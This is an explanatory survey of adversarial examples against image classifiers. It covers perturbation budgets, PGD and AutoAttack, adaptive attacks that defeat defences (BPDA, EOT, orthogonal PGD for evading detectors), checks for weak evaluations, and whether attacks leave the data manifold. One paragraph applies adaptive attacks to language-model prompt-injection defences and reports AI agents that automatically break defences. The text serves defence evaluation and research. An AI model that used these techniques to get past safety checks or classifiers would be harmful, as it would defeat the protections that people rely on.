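# Manifold detection, input purification and data-subset ensembles as defences against adversarial examples

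## Adversarial examples and how defences against them are tested

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The standard case is an image classifier, a neural network that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. In 2013 researchers showed that networks that are accurate on ordinary photographs fail on photographs whose pixels an attacker has changed in the right way, often by too little for a person to notice. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of image classifiers under attack, includes for reference one network with ordinary training, which labels 94.78% of unaltered test images correctly and 0.0% of the attacked ones.

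Researchers have proposed many defences against adversarial examples. Some train the network on attacked images. Others put a detector in front of the network, clean or rebuild the input before classification, or replace a single network with several. Most of these defences stop the attacks their designers had in mind, so testing is the hard part. A measure of how well a defence works means little unless we know what the attacker could change, what the attacker knew and how hard the attacker tried.

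### Perturbations and budgets

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual definition of an adversarial example. Let f be the classifier and x a natural input with true label y. An altered input x′ is an adversarial example if the distance ‖x′ − x‖ is small and f(x′) ≠ y. In a targeted attack, the attacker also picks a wrong label t in advance and needs f(x′) = t. The difference δ = x′ − x is the perturbation, and the largest distance the attacker may use is the perturbation budget, ε.

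Researchers mostly use one of two norms to measure how small a perturbation is. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single input number. The l2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and perturbed inputs, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A colour image stores three numbers per pixel (red, green and blue), each from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide them by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. An l-infinity budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker raise or lower every number in the image by up to 8 steps on the original scale, about 3% of the range. For example, a red value of 120 could change to anything from 112 to 128.

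Most results come from two image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and researchers commonly test on it at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers per image. The usual budgets are 8/255 in l-infinity or 0.5 in l2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in l-infinity for ImageNet.

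Under the l2 budget of 0.5, the attacker may change a single number by half its range, or spread the change evenly over all 3,072 numbers, moving each by only about 2.3 steps. A perturbation that moves every number by the full 8 steps has an l2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the limit.

These norms are an imperfect proxy for whether a picture still shows what it showed before. Shifting a photograph sideways by a few pixels can produce a huge l-infinity distance without changing what it shows. A change that is small in l-infinity distance can also alter what a picture shows. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, showed people CIFAR-10 images that an attack had altered within 8/255 and estimated that the original label no longer fitted roughly 10% of them. Their human study was small, but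 it suggests that a perfect score at this budget is not a sensible goal.

### Why tiny changes add up

A linear classifier shows the mechanism with nothing hidden. It multiplies each input number xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds up the products, and answers "cat" if the total is above zero and "dog" if it is below. An attacker who wants to lower the score reduces every input that has a positive weight by ε and raises every input that has a negative weight by ε. Each of these changes lowers the score by ε|wᵢ|, so the whole perturbation moves it by

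ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

No other perturbation within the same l-infinity budget moves it further.

Suppose a linear classifier labels a CIFAR-10 image "cat" if its score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. The image consists of 3,072 numbers, and each has a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. Changing one number by 8/255 shifts the score by only about 0.0003. Changing all of them by 8/255, each in the direction that lowers the score, lowers it by 30.72 × 8/255, or about 0.96. An image with a score of 0.5 then ends at −0.46, and the classifier labels it "dog".

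Random noise of the same size has far less effect, because its contributions mostly cancel. If the attacker chose each sign at random, the typical shift would be about 0.017, some 55 times smaller. That factor is the square root of the number of inputs, so it increases with image size and is about 388 for ImageNet. A classifier can therefore tolerate random noise that looks as strong as an adversarial perturbation that makes it misclassify the image.

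Many deep networks, though not linear overall, are close to linear over small distances. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) lists this local linearity as one proposed explanation for adversarial examples, alongside networks' reliance on non-robust features and their weak generalisation to unfamiliar data. An attacker doesn't need to know which explanation is right, because for any differentiable network the gradient of the loss can be used in place of the weights above. The loss measures how wrong the output is, and its gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes with each input number.

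### Projected gradient descent and AutoAttack

The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), computes this gradient once and moves every input number by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Because the network bends, one big step often misses. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small ones:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around x.
2. Run the network and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every input number.
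3. Move every number by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Put back to the limit any number that has strayed more than ε from its original value, or outside the valid pixel range.
5. Return to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds.

Each round computes xᵢ₊₁ = Proj(xᵢ + α · sign(∇L(xᵢ, y))), where L is the loss and Proj is the clipping in step 4. For an l2 budget, the attacker replaces the sign with the gradient scaled to unit length, and Proj projects the point onto an l2 ball. Bartoldson and colleagues use ten rounds with α = 2/255 in training. Ten such steps cover 20/255, more than the full width of the allowed interval (16/255), so the search can cross the whole interval wherever it starts.

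A poor choice of PGD settings can make a defence look stronger than it is. In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists them as two versions of PGD with automatic step sizes; FAB, which looks for the nearest point across the decision boundary; and Square Attack, which searches at random without using gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds on it.

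### What the attacker has and what the attacker takes into account

Attackers differ in how much access they have to the model. A white-box attacker has the architecture, the weights and whatever else the defence uses, and can compute gradients. An attacker with query access can only submit inputs and see the output probabilities, or perhaps just the label, and must find a good direction in which to change the input by trial and error. A transfer-only attacker has no access to the target, so it builds adversarial examples on another network and relies on transfer, the tendency of such examples to fool more than one model.

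Attacks also differ in whether they take account of the defence, which is separate from how much access the attacker has to the model. An oblivious attack targets the undefended model, while an adaptive attack targets the defended system and is designed once the defence is fixed and fully known. For example, if someone downloads a classifier's weights, runs PGD on the bare classifier and then feeds the results through a purifier, the attack is oblivious even though they have white-box access to the classifier. This test measures how well the purifier handles attackers who don't know it exists.

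An adaptive attack on the same system would also compute gradients through the purifier. The attacker uses a smooth approximation of the purifier if it has no useful gradient (BPDA), and averages the gradients over many draws if it is random (EOT).

Researchers usually assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the defence, partly because secrets leak and research code is mostly public. Tramèr and colleagues could get the source code of every defence they examined. Such a white-box attacker can also do everything a weaker attacker can, so a defence that truly withstands white-box attacks withstands weaker ones too.

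### Robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. The denominator is all the test inputs, as *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) states, so images the model misclassifies without an attack also lower robust accuracy.

A network's measured robustness depends on the strongest attack tried against it. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) tests the same CIFAR-10 network under several attacks and reports 60.12% accuracy against single-step FGSM, 49.83% against 100-step PGD and 48.18% against AutoAttack.

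Different attacks also fail on different images. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compares two attacks that are limited to changing a few pixels. Across its CIFAR-10 tests, the new attack broke 455 images that the established one missed, and missed 263 that the established one broke. Careful evaluators therefore count a defence as successful on an image only if every attack fails on it.

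Empirical robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because a better attack can lower it but never raise it. A lower bound requires a certificate, which is a proof that no change within a stated limit alters the prediction on a given input. Strong attacks are slow, so researchers often run them on a subset of the test images, which adds sampling error. With 1,000 images and a score near 50%, the margin of error is about three percentage points either way.

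### Scoring a detector

A detector gives each input a suspicion score and rejects inputs that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more adversarial examples but also rejects more clean inputs, so the catch rate can't be interpreted on its own. Evaluations therefore usually fix the false-positive rate, the share of clean inputs the detector wrongly rejects, at a tolerable level such as 5% or 1%. The true-positive rate is then the share of adversarial examples it rejects at that threshold.

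Many papers instead report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random adversarial example gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean input. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), for instance, reports AUC for its own detector and for an older one called LID, whose AUC on CIFAR-10 ranges from 67.90% to 92.65% depending on the attack. A detector with a high AUC can still miss many adversarial examples. If the scores of clean and adversarial inputs follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 90% catches about 57% of adversarial examples at a 5% false-positive rate, and only about 30% at 1%.

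Evaluations should report rejected inputs separately, because a rejection is neither a right answer nor a wrong one. Suppose an attacker alters 1,000 images, the detector rejects 700, and the classifier labels 100 of the remaining 300 correctly. The detector's true-positive rate is 70%. Robust accuracy is 80% if every rejection counts as a success, 33% if only accepted images are considered, and 10% if only correct labels out of all 1,000 images count.

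An attack is usually counted as successful only if the input gets past the detector and the classifier then mislabels it, which gives the 80% figure. This is reasonable if a human can review the rejected inputs, but much less so for a system that has to act on every input. Rejections of clean images also have to count as errors, because otherwise a detector that rejects everything would get a perfect score.

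### Adversarial training as the yardstick

Any new defence has to beat adversarial training, which means training the network on attacked images instead of, or alongside, the ordinary ones. Formally, the goal is to find weights θ that minimise the worst-case loss, max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) over every perturbation δ within the budget, averaged over the training data. In practice, an inner loop of PGD approximates the maximum for each batch of images, and an outer loop updates the weights using the resulting attacked images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that an inner loop of ten iterations takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary training step.

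Progress has been real but slow. The table gives entries from RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list at 8/255.

| Entry | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training with PGD (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse (2024) | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
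| Stable Neural ODE (2021) | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

The best current figure on the list is 73.71%, achieved by the network of Bartoldson and colleagues, which was trained on 300 million synthetic images in addition to CIFAR-10's own. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 98 defended models on the list, none of them published after 2024.

The last two rows show why the list has a separate column for the best known attack. MeanSparse adds an operator to a trained network that suppresses small variations in its internal signals. It would rank first under AutoAttack alone, but PGD with a smooth approximation of that operator moves it to second. Stable Neural ODE builds on another entry's network, and adversarial examples made for that network lower its accuracy by a further seven points.

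Some work not on the RobustBench list reports higher accuracy under attack. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, AAAI 2025) reports 74.97% under AutoAttack and 95.76% clean accuracy, also from adversarial training. Wang reports 76.4% for the leading RobustBench network with a new classification layer on top, under an attack that Wang designed for the purpose. Without the new layer, the network scored 74.1% in that test. The 2.3-point gain has not yet been tested with the kind of outside attack that lowered MeanSparse's ranking.

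Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Bunzel compared the listed CIFAR-10 models with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar architecture and found the listed models 7.59 percentage points less accurate on average. Adding computing power also looks like an impractical way to reach human-level robustness. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching it on CIFAR-10 by scale alone would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with somewhat more than 10²¹ for their own record network.

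*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) explains that RobustBench excludes defences that rely on randomness or optimisation loops at test time, because adaptive attacks frequently break them and testing them properly takes a lot of compute. This rules out many purifiers and every ensemble that picks its network at random. Their scores therefore come mostly from their designers' own tests, which makes them hard to compare directly with other kinds of defence.

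Detectors are based on the idea that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold (the region that natural inputs occupy), so a separate component can recognise and reject them. Purification is based on the idea that adversarial perturbations are fragile, so altering or rebuilding the image destroys them but leaves its content recognisable. Ensembles are based on the idea that a perturbation made for one network will often fail on another that was trained on different data or that the attacker could not predict.

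## Attacks designed with knowledge of the defence

Adaptive attacks test a defence as cryptographers test a cipher. Under Kerckhoffs' principle, cryptographers assume that the attacker knows the encryption algorithm and lacks only the key.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) applies the same rule to classifiers. A defender may keep a secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet both conditions, but a fixed random vector added to the network's output fails the second, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

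Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that designers who change a defence after testing it need a new adaptive attack on the new version. The final attack is like a final run on held-out test data, which loses its value once the designers start tuning against it.

Carlini and colleagues treat an oblivious attack as a minimum test that does not predict how well a defence will perform later. They also reject artificial limits on an attacker's computing power, since few realistic attackers could run 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000.

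### Obfuscated gradients

PGD only works if the gradient points towards inputs that the classifier gets wrong. In gradient masking, a defence makes the gradient useless for finding these inputs without removing any of them. Athalye and colleagues use the narrower term obfuscated gradients for masking that the defence's design necessarily causes, and they describe three kinds.

Shattered gradients are gradients that are missing or wrong. Rounding and JPEG compression cause them because their output stays constant under tiny changes to the input and then jumps. Numerical error can have the same effect by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) traces zero gradients in networks trained on voting data to the limits of floating-point arithmetic. Suppose a two-class network scores the right class 20 points above the wrong one. Its probability for the right class is then about 0.999999998, which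 a 32-bit number stores as exactly 1. The standard loss and its gradient both become zero, and PGD stops, even though the network is no more robust. A modified loss function fixes the problem.

Stochastic gradients arise when a defence makes random choices at test time, such as how to resize the image or which neurons to switch off. The gradient from one run reflects only the choices made in that run, so a perturbation fitted to it may not work on the next run, when the choices differ.

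Vanishing and exploding gradients come from very long computations. Some defences run a network many times, feeding each output back in as the next input, which amounts to one extremely deep network. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients, multiplies the slopes of all the layers together. A slope of 0.9 at each of 100 layers shrinks the gradient to about 0.00003 of its size, and a slope of 1.1 multiplies it by nearly 14,000, so in both cases the gradient is of little use to an attacker.

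### BPDA

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) deals with a step that has no useful gradient:

1. Find a smooth function that gives roughly the same output as the troublesome step.
2. Run the whole defended system forwards with the real step in place, so that the loss is the true one.
3. Compute the gradient backwards, using the smooth function in place of the real step.
4. Take an ordinary PGD step with this gradient, and repeat.

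Many defences clean an image without changing it much, so the simplest stand-in for the cleaning step is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a slope of 1.

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value, from 0 to 255, to the nearest multiple of 16, then passes the rounded values to a linear classifier with four inputs. The classifier adds the first and third values, subtracts the second and fourth, adds 84, and answers "cat" if the result is positive and "dog" if it is negative. The attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8.

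For the image (107, 99, 57, 141), the rounded values are (112, 96, 64, 144) and the score is 20, so the answer is "cat". Raising the first value from 107 to 108 changes nothing, since both round to 112. Small changes to the other values also have no effect, so the gradient is zero except where a rounded value jumps. PGD multiplies its step size by the sign of the gradient, and the sign of zero is zero, so it never moves.

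If the attacker treats rounding as the identity on the backward pass, the gradient equals the classifier's weights: +1, −1, +1, −1. To lower the score, the attacker reduces the first and third values and raises the second and fourth, each by 2 per step.

| Step | Pixel values | After rounding | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 107, 99, 57, 141 | 112, 96, 64, 144 | 20 | cat |
| 1 | 105, 101, 55, 143 | 112, 96, 48, 144 | 4 | cat |
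| 2 | 103, 103, 53, 145 | 96, 96, 48, 144 | −12 | dog |
| 3 | 101, 105, 51, 147 | 96, 112, 48, 144 | −28 | dog |
| 4 | 99, 107, 49, 149 | 96, 112, 48, 144 | −28 | dog |

The label flips after two steps, using half the budget. The fourth value never crosses a rounding boundary, but the other three each jump by 16, twice as much as the attacker could have changed them directly. In a large image with evenly spread values, about half would cross a boundary and jump by 16, so the average shift would be 8, the same as with no defence.

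Athalye and colleagues used the identity in this way against bit-depth reduction (coarser rounding of the kind above) and JPEG compression. For thermometer encoding, which turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros, they used a smooth ramp instead. Its designers had combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, about 8/255. BPDA reduced this to 30%, below the 47% that adversarial training achieved alone. The network had trained on a weak attack and learned to resist only that one.

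Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) has to run the defence's real operation in the forward pass and use the approximation only in the backward pass. Using the ramp approximation in both passes made the attack on thermometer encoding many times less effective. BPDA also often needs more iterations than ordinary PGD, because each gradient is slightly wrong.

Athalye and colleagues also propose a change of variable for attacking defences that run a long optimisation loop. Suppose the loop g moves an image to a nearby point on some surface, such as the set of images that a generative model can produce. The attacker looks for a smooth function h whose outputs the loop does not change, so that g(h(z)) = h(z), and then searches over z instead of over pixels. The gradient then has to pass only through the classifier and h, not through the loop.

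### EOT

Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with randomness. At each PGD step the attacker runs the defence n times with fresh random choices r₁, …, rₙ, computes a gradient each time and uses the average:

(1/n) · (∇f_r₁(x) + … + ∇f_rₙ(x)).

Averaging the gradient over n random draws of the defence approximates the gradient of the defence's average output. The part of the gradient that depends on the random choice shrinks by a factor of roughly √n, so 20 draws reduce it by a factor of about 4.5, while the part common to all draws remains.

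Stochastic activation pruning switches off randomly chosen neurons in each layer. Its designers tested it only against an attack that takes a single step along the gradient. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten random draws at each step, fixed a numerical fault that made the gradients explode, and reduced the defence's CIFAR-10 accuracy to 0% with perturbations of at most 0.031.

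The attack has to use fresh random draws. In another defence's evaluation, the attack used a small fixed set of random patterns, and the perturbation overfitted to them. Carlini and colleagues recommend first attacking a version of the defence with its randomness fixed to one value, which takes little work. If the attack fails even then, randomness can't be the reason, and the attack probably has a bug.

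### Getting past a detector as well

To evade a detector, the attacker has to fool the classifier f and also keep the detector's suspicion score g below the threshold. The traditional approach is to minimise a single loss, L(f) + λ·g, where L(f) decreases as f gets closer to predicting the attacker's chosen wrong label and λ sets the weight on the suspicion score.

Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) explain in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* that λ is difficult to choose. If λ is too large, the attack uses its perturbation budget to make the image look harmless to the detector, but the classifier still labels it correctly. If λ is too small, the attack thoroughly fools the classifier, but the detector rejects the image. The paper calls this perturbation waste. The right λ is not known in advance and can change during a single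 search.

Their selective method drops λ. At each step, it attacks only the detector if the classifier already gives the chosen wrong label, and only the classifier otherwise. This way, it uses none of its budget on a goal that the image already meets.

The two gradients often point in nearly opposite directions, though, so each step can undo the one before. The orthogonal method removes from each step the part that would disturb the other goal. Let a be the gradient of the classifier's loss and b the gradient of the detector's score. For a step against the classifier, the attacker replaces a with

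a − (a·b / ‖b‖²) b,

which is at right angles to b.

Suppose the gradient of the classifier's loss is a = (3, 4) and the gradient of the suspicion score is b = (−1, 0). For small α, a step of −αa lowers the loss by about 25α but raises the suspicion score by about 3α. Removing the component of a along b gives the corrected gradient (0, 4). A step of −α(0, 4) lowers the loss by only about 16α, but leaves the suspicion score unchanged to a first approximation.

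Bryniarski and colleagues defeated four published detectors with these methods, and neither method was consistently better. With a perturbation budget of 0.01, the selective method succeeded on 83% of images against one detector, and the orthogonal method on 37%. Against another detector, set to reject half of all clean images, the orthogonal method succeeded on 93% and the selective method on about 50%. They warn against applying either method blindly to new defences.

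Changing the attack's objective sometimes works better. PGD tends to produce examples on which the network is unusually confident, and attacks that look for the smallest perturbation stop just across the decision boundary. A detector can learn to spot these side effects without detecting adversarial examples in general. Tramèr and colleagues avoid both by picking a real image of another class and minimising the squared distance between the network's class scores for that image and for the adversarial one, so that the scores look like those of an ordinary image. Against a randomised detector, EOT had mostly failed with the usual loss, but with this one every adversarial example evaded detection.

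### Transfer from a copy

If the defended model's gradients are useless, even a white-box attacker can craft adversarial examples on a substitute model and transfer them to the defended one. Carlini and colleagues advise making the substitute as similar as possible to the defended model and training it on the same data. When a defence adds layers to an ordinary network, the network without those layers is a good first substitute. Examples transfer better if they fool the substitute with high confidence or fool several substitutes.

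A successful transfer attack is strong evidence against a defence, but a failed one is only weak evidence that the defence works. Tramèr and colleagues note that two networks with the same architecture can differ greatly inside if they were trained from different random weights. Even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they usually can't disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy or less. They work best when the attacker can turn the defended model into a nearly identical one that is easier to attack.

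### Simple attacks fitted to each defence

Tramèr and colleagues consistently built simpler attacks than those in the original papers. They started with plain gradient descent on a suitable loss and added complications only when that failed, because it is easier to see why a simple attack isn't working. They included every preprocessing step in the attack but left out extra loss terms where possible. If a defence had many parts, they looked for the one or two whose failure would cause the rest to fail.

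They also ask for a consistent loss, one where a higher value always means a stronger attack. Many published evaluations used a loss that did not reliably track attack success, so the attack could fail even with a perfect optimiser.

Tramèr and colleagues' work on k-Winners-Take-All shows how they fit an attack to a defence. The defence keeps the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the input changes which neurons are active. Its designers reported that the adversarially trained version had 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255, using attacks of 20 to 40 steps. When Tramèr and colleagues ran 400 steps, the loss fluctuated and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by luck. They then plotted the loss around some clean images and saw flat stretches separated by sudden jumps.

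A gradient measured at a single point on such a surface describes only the flat stretch around it. The attack therefore averaged gradients over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image at each step, which recovered the overall slope. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0.16%. The attack requires a lot of computation, about two million gradients per image.

### Signs of a weak evaluation

Several results are impossible, or nearly so, if an attack is working properly. Athalye et al. and Carlini et al. list most of the ones below.

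| Result | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| Many-step PGD does no better than FGSM | More steps should help a lot, so the search is probably stuck |
| Accuracy is still falling when the attack stops | The attack hasn't converged; doubling the steps should make no difference |
| A larger budget doesn't lower accuracy | The attacker could always use the smaller perturbation |
| Accuracy stays above guessing at an l-infinity budget of 0.5 | The attacker can turn any image into solid grey |
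| Random search or a query-only attack succeeds where PGD fails | The gradient is probably masked |
| The adaptive attack is no stronger than the oblivious one | Unless both succeed almost every time, the tester has probably not adapted the attack to the defence |

The original evaluation of thermometer encoding showed one of these signs. Adversarial examples transferred from another network lowered its accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack lowered it only to 80%. A white-box attacker can also use transferred examples, so accuracy under the white-box attack should have been no higher than 67%.

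*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) turned such signs into automatic checks. One flags an image if its gradient is exactly zero. Another samples 100 random points within a distance of 0.001 of the image and flags it if the loss changes by 10% or more on average. A third flags an attack if its last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total fall in the loss, which means the attack stopped too early. The checks also look for examples that fool the simplified model used to build the attack but fail on the real defence, a sign that the attack isn't truly adaptive.

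Their checks also found that the PGD versions in four widely used code libraries returned the last point of the search, even if an earlier point had already fooled the network. The libraries therefore counted some successful attacks as failures.

These tests are worth running, but they only rule out known faults and don't establish robustness. Carlini and colleagues describe their own checklist as neither necessary nor sufficient, and a defence can satisfy every item and still fail completely. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still relies on three of the 2018 checks: more steps, larger budgets, and a comparison of white-box with black-box attacks.

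### What guidance from 2025 and 2026 adds

Researchers now place less trust in any fixed set of attacks. According to *AMRM-Pure* (2026), AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of purifiers built on diffusion models (generators that create images by removing noise step by step). The paper tests its own purifier with 200 PGD steps and 20 random draws per step, computing 4,000 exact gradients per image. In *Auto-ART*, Talluri (2026) recommends at least 50 draws for randomised defences and a quick screen for masked gradients before any attack that needs a lot of compute. Talluri concludes that no single procedure yet covers both deterministic and randomised defences.

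Testers now also compare several kinds of gradient. *Keep It Real* (2025) attacks defences based on image compression with the true gradient and with gradients computed by replacing the compression step with either the identity function or a small network. One defence held up well against the true gradient but failed against the substitutes and black-box attacks, a clear case of gradient masking. Against another, the true gradient was the best or nearly the best attack, which suggests that the defence's robustness was real. The network substitute was still sometimes stronger at the larger budget of 16/255, so a comparison at one budget isn't enough.

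The attack code needs testing too. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes AttackBench, which compares attack implementations under one standard procedure and ranks them on a public leaderboard.

*The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023) extends adaptation to attackers who can only submit inputs and see labels. It distinguishes adapted attacks, which a person configures in advance to get round a known defence, from self-adaptive attacks, which use reinforcement learning to adjust their own settings as the system responds. Defences that watch for suspicious sequences of queries stopped some adapted attacks but not self-adaptive ones.

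The same lessons apply to language models. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found in *The Attacker Moves Second* that testing with fixed lists of known attacks and small computing budgets makes weak defences look strong. They don't consider a defence secure if a cluster of graphics processors can overcome it in a day. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) likewise optimises its attacks against the defence in place.

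It is now an open question whether software can design adaptive attacks. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues held that these attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own analysis. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving AI agents the paper and code for 75 implementations of image defences and asking for working adversarial examples. The best agent succeeded on 21% of the 51 research implementations, and another broke 75% of the 24 simplified for teaching. Those agents ran on models from early 2025 or before. By March 2026, *Claudini* had reported that AI agents devised attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, and it proposed such automated searches as the minimum test for any new defence.

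## Whether adversarial examples lie off the data manifold

Detectors and purifiers both rely on the manifold hypothesis, which holds that natural images lie on or near a thin, curved surface within the space of all possible images. This surface, called the data manifold, has a much lower dimension than the space around it. A CIFAR-10 image is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, one for each colour value of each pixel, and almost every point in that space looks like coloured static. Photographs vary in far fewer ways, such as the angle of the object, the lighting and the background. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) estimates that the images in one CIFAR-10 class vary along only about 20 dimensions. It gives a similar figure for ImageNet classes, although their images are much larger.

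A classifier trains only on inputs near the data manifold, so training does not constrain its answers elsewhere. *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017) argues that because an adversarial perturbation makes no meaningful change to a picture, it must push the input off the manifold rather than turn it into another natural picture. If that is right, a detector can reject inputs that lie too far from the manifold, and a purifier can move them back.

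Even when adversarial examples lie off the manifold, such a defence can survive an adaptive attack only if the defender can measure how far off an input is and the attacker cannot find adversarial examples that measure as normal. An attack that ignores the manifold could always produce examples off it, even if an attack designed to stay close would also succeed.

### Along the manifold and across it

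Very close to an image, the manifold is nearly flat. Any perturbation δ then splits into a part along the manifold and a part at right angles to it, with

‖δ‖² = ‖δ_along‖² + ‖δ_across‖².

Moving along the manifold turns a picture of a cat into another natural picture, such as one of the same cat facing slightly further left, whereas moving off it produces an image no camera would record.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, showed that a classifier can be perfect on the manifold while its decision boundary runs just beside it. Two dimensions are enough to see how. Suppose every natural input lies on the horizontal axis of a plane, so that its second coordinate is 0. Cats have a first coordinate of 1 or more and dogs of −1 or less. The classifier computes

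score = x₁ cos θ + x₂ sin θ

and answers "cat" if the score is positive. The angle θ is the tilt of the boundary. At 0° the boundary is a vertical line between the two classes, and near 90° it lies almost flat along the axis where the data are.

On natural inputs the score is just x₁ cos θ, which has the same sign as x₁ for every tilt below 90°, so all these classifiers are 100% accurate. But the cat at (1, 0) is only cos θ from the boundary. The shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary moves the cat cos² θ along the axis and cos θ sin θ across it.

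| Tilt | Shortest perturbation | Part along the data | Part across the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| 60° | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.433 |
| 80° | 0.174 | 0.030 | 0.171 |
| 89° | 0.017 | 0.0003 | 0.017 |

Real data vary at least slightly in every direction, but this does little to limit the tilt. Tanay and Griffin calculated that if the variance in the tilt direction is a millionth of the variance in the other direction, tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of the classifications. In the example above, the same tilt reduces the cat's distance from the boundary from 0.99 to 0.16. In their experiments with linear classifiers, strong regularisation (a penalty on large weights) kept the tilt small.

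They proposed tilting because they doubted that the sum of many tiny changes could explain adversarial examples on its own. Enlarging an image increases the attacker's total effect on the score, but it also increases the clean image's score. When they enlarged handwritten digits from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, the l2 distance needed to fool a linear classifier on 99% of them rose from 4.6 to 31. The distance grew roughly in proportion to image width, so the perturbation was as visible as before.

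### Evidence that attacks leave the manifold

In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) tested the assumption with a PixelCNN, a generative network that learns the distribution of its training images. It predicts each colour value in an image from the values before it, and the product of the probabilities it gives to the actual values is the image's likelihood. The researchers trained it on clean CIFAR-10 images and attacked a separate classifier with FGSM, an early form of PGD and two other methods, changing each colour value by at most 8/255 of its range. The attacked images typically had likelihoods several orders of magnitude lower than clean ones, although the PixelCNN was trained without any information about the attacks or the classifier.

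To turn this into a test, they rank each new image's likelihood among those of the training images. If T of the N training images are no more likely than the new one, its p-value is (T + 1)/(N + 1). An image at least as likely as only 499 of 50,000 training images gets a p-value of about 0.01. Clean test images produced p-values spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as expected, while the p-values of attacked images were clearly uneven.

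Random noise of the same size also lowered the likelihood, but it reduced the classifier's accuracy far less. A low likelihood is therefore a sign of a disturbed image, but many disturbed images are harmless. The attacks were also oblivious, meaning they were not designed to evade the defence.

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) built a data set whose manifold they knew, so they didn't have to estimate it. The data set, FONTS, consists of the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated at random by a known formula. For any altered image, they could search over those transformations for the nearest natural image. The nearest natural image to a PGD adversarial example was almost always the original, so the perturbation had left the manifold at nearly a right angle. Their explanation is that a well-trained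 classifier has almost no loss anywhere on the manifold near a test image, so the loss is flat along the manifold and its gradient can only point perpendicular to it.

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, propose that training produces such a boundary in two phases. The decision boundary first moves quickly to lie close to the whole manifold, then more slowly develops shallow dimples that put each training image just on the correct side. In their account, the network's output changes steeply perpendicular to the manifold, which lets the dimples stay shallow and makes training easier, but also means that a tiny step off the manifold changes the answer. On CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell quickly in the first few rounds of training and then fluctuated without falling further, as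 the account predicts.

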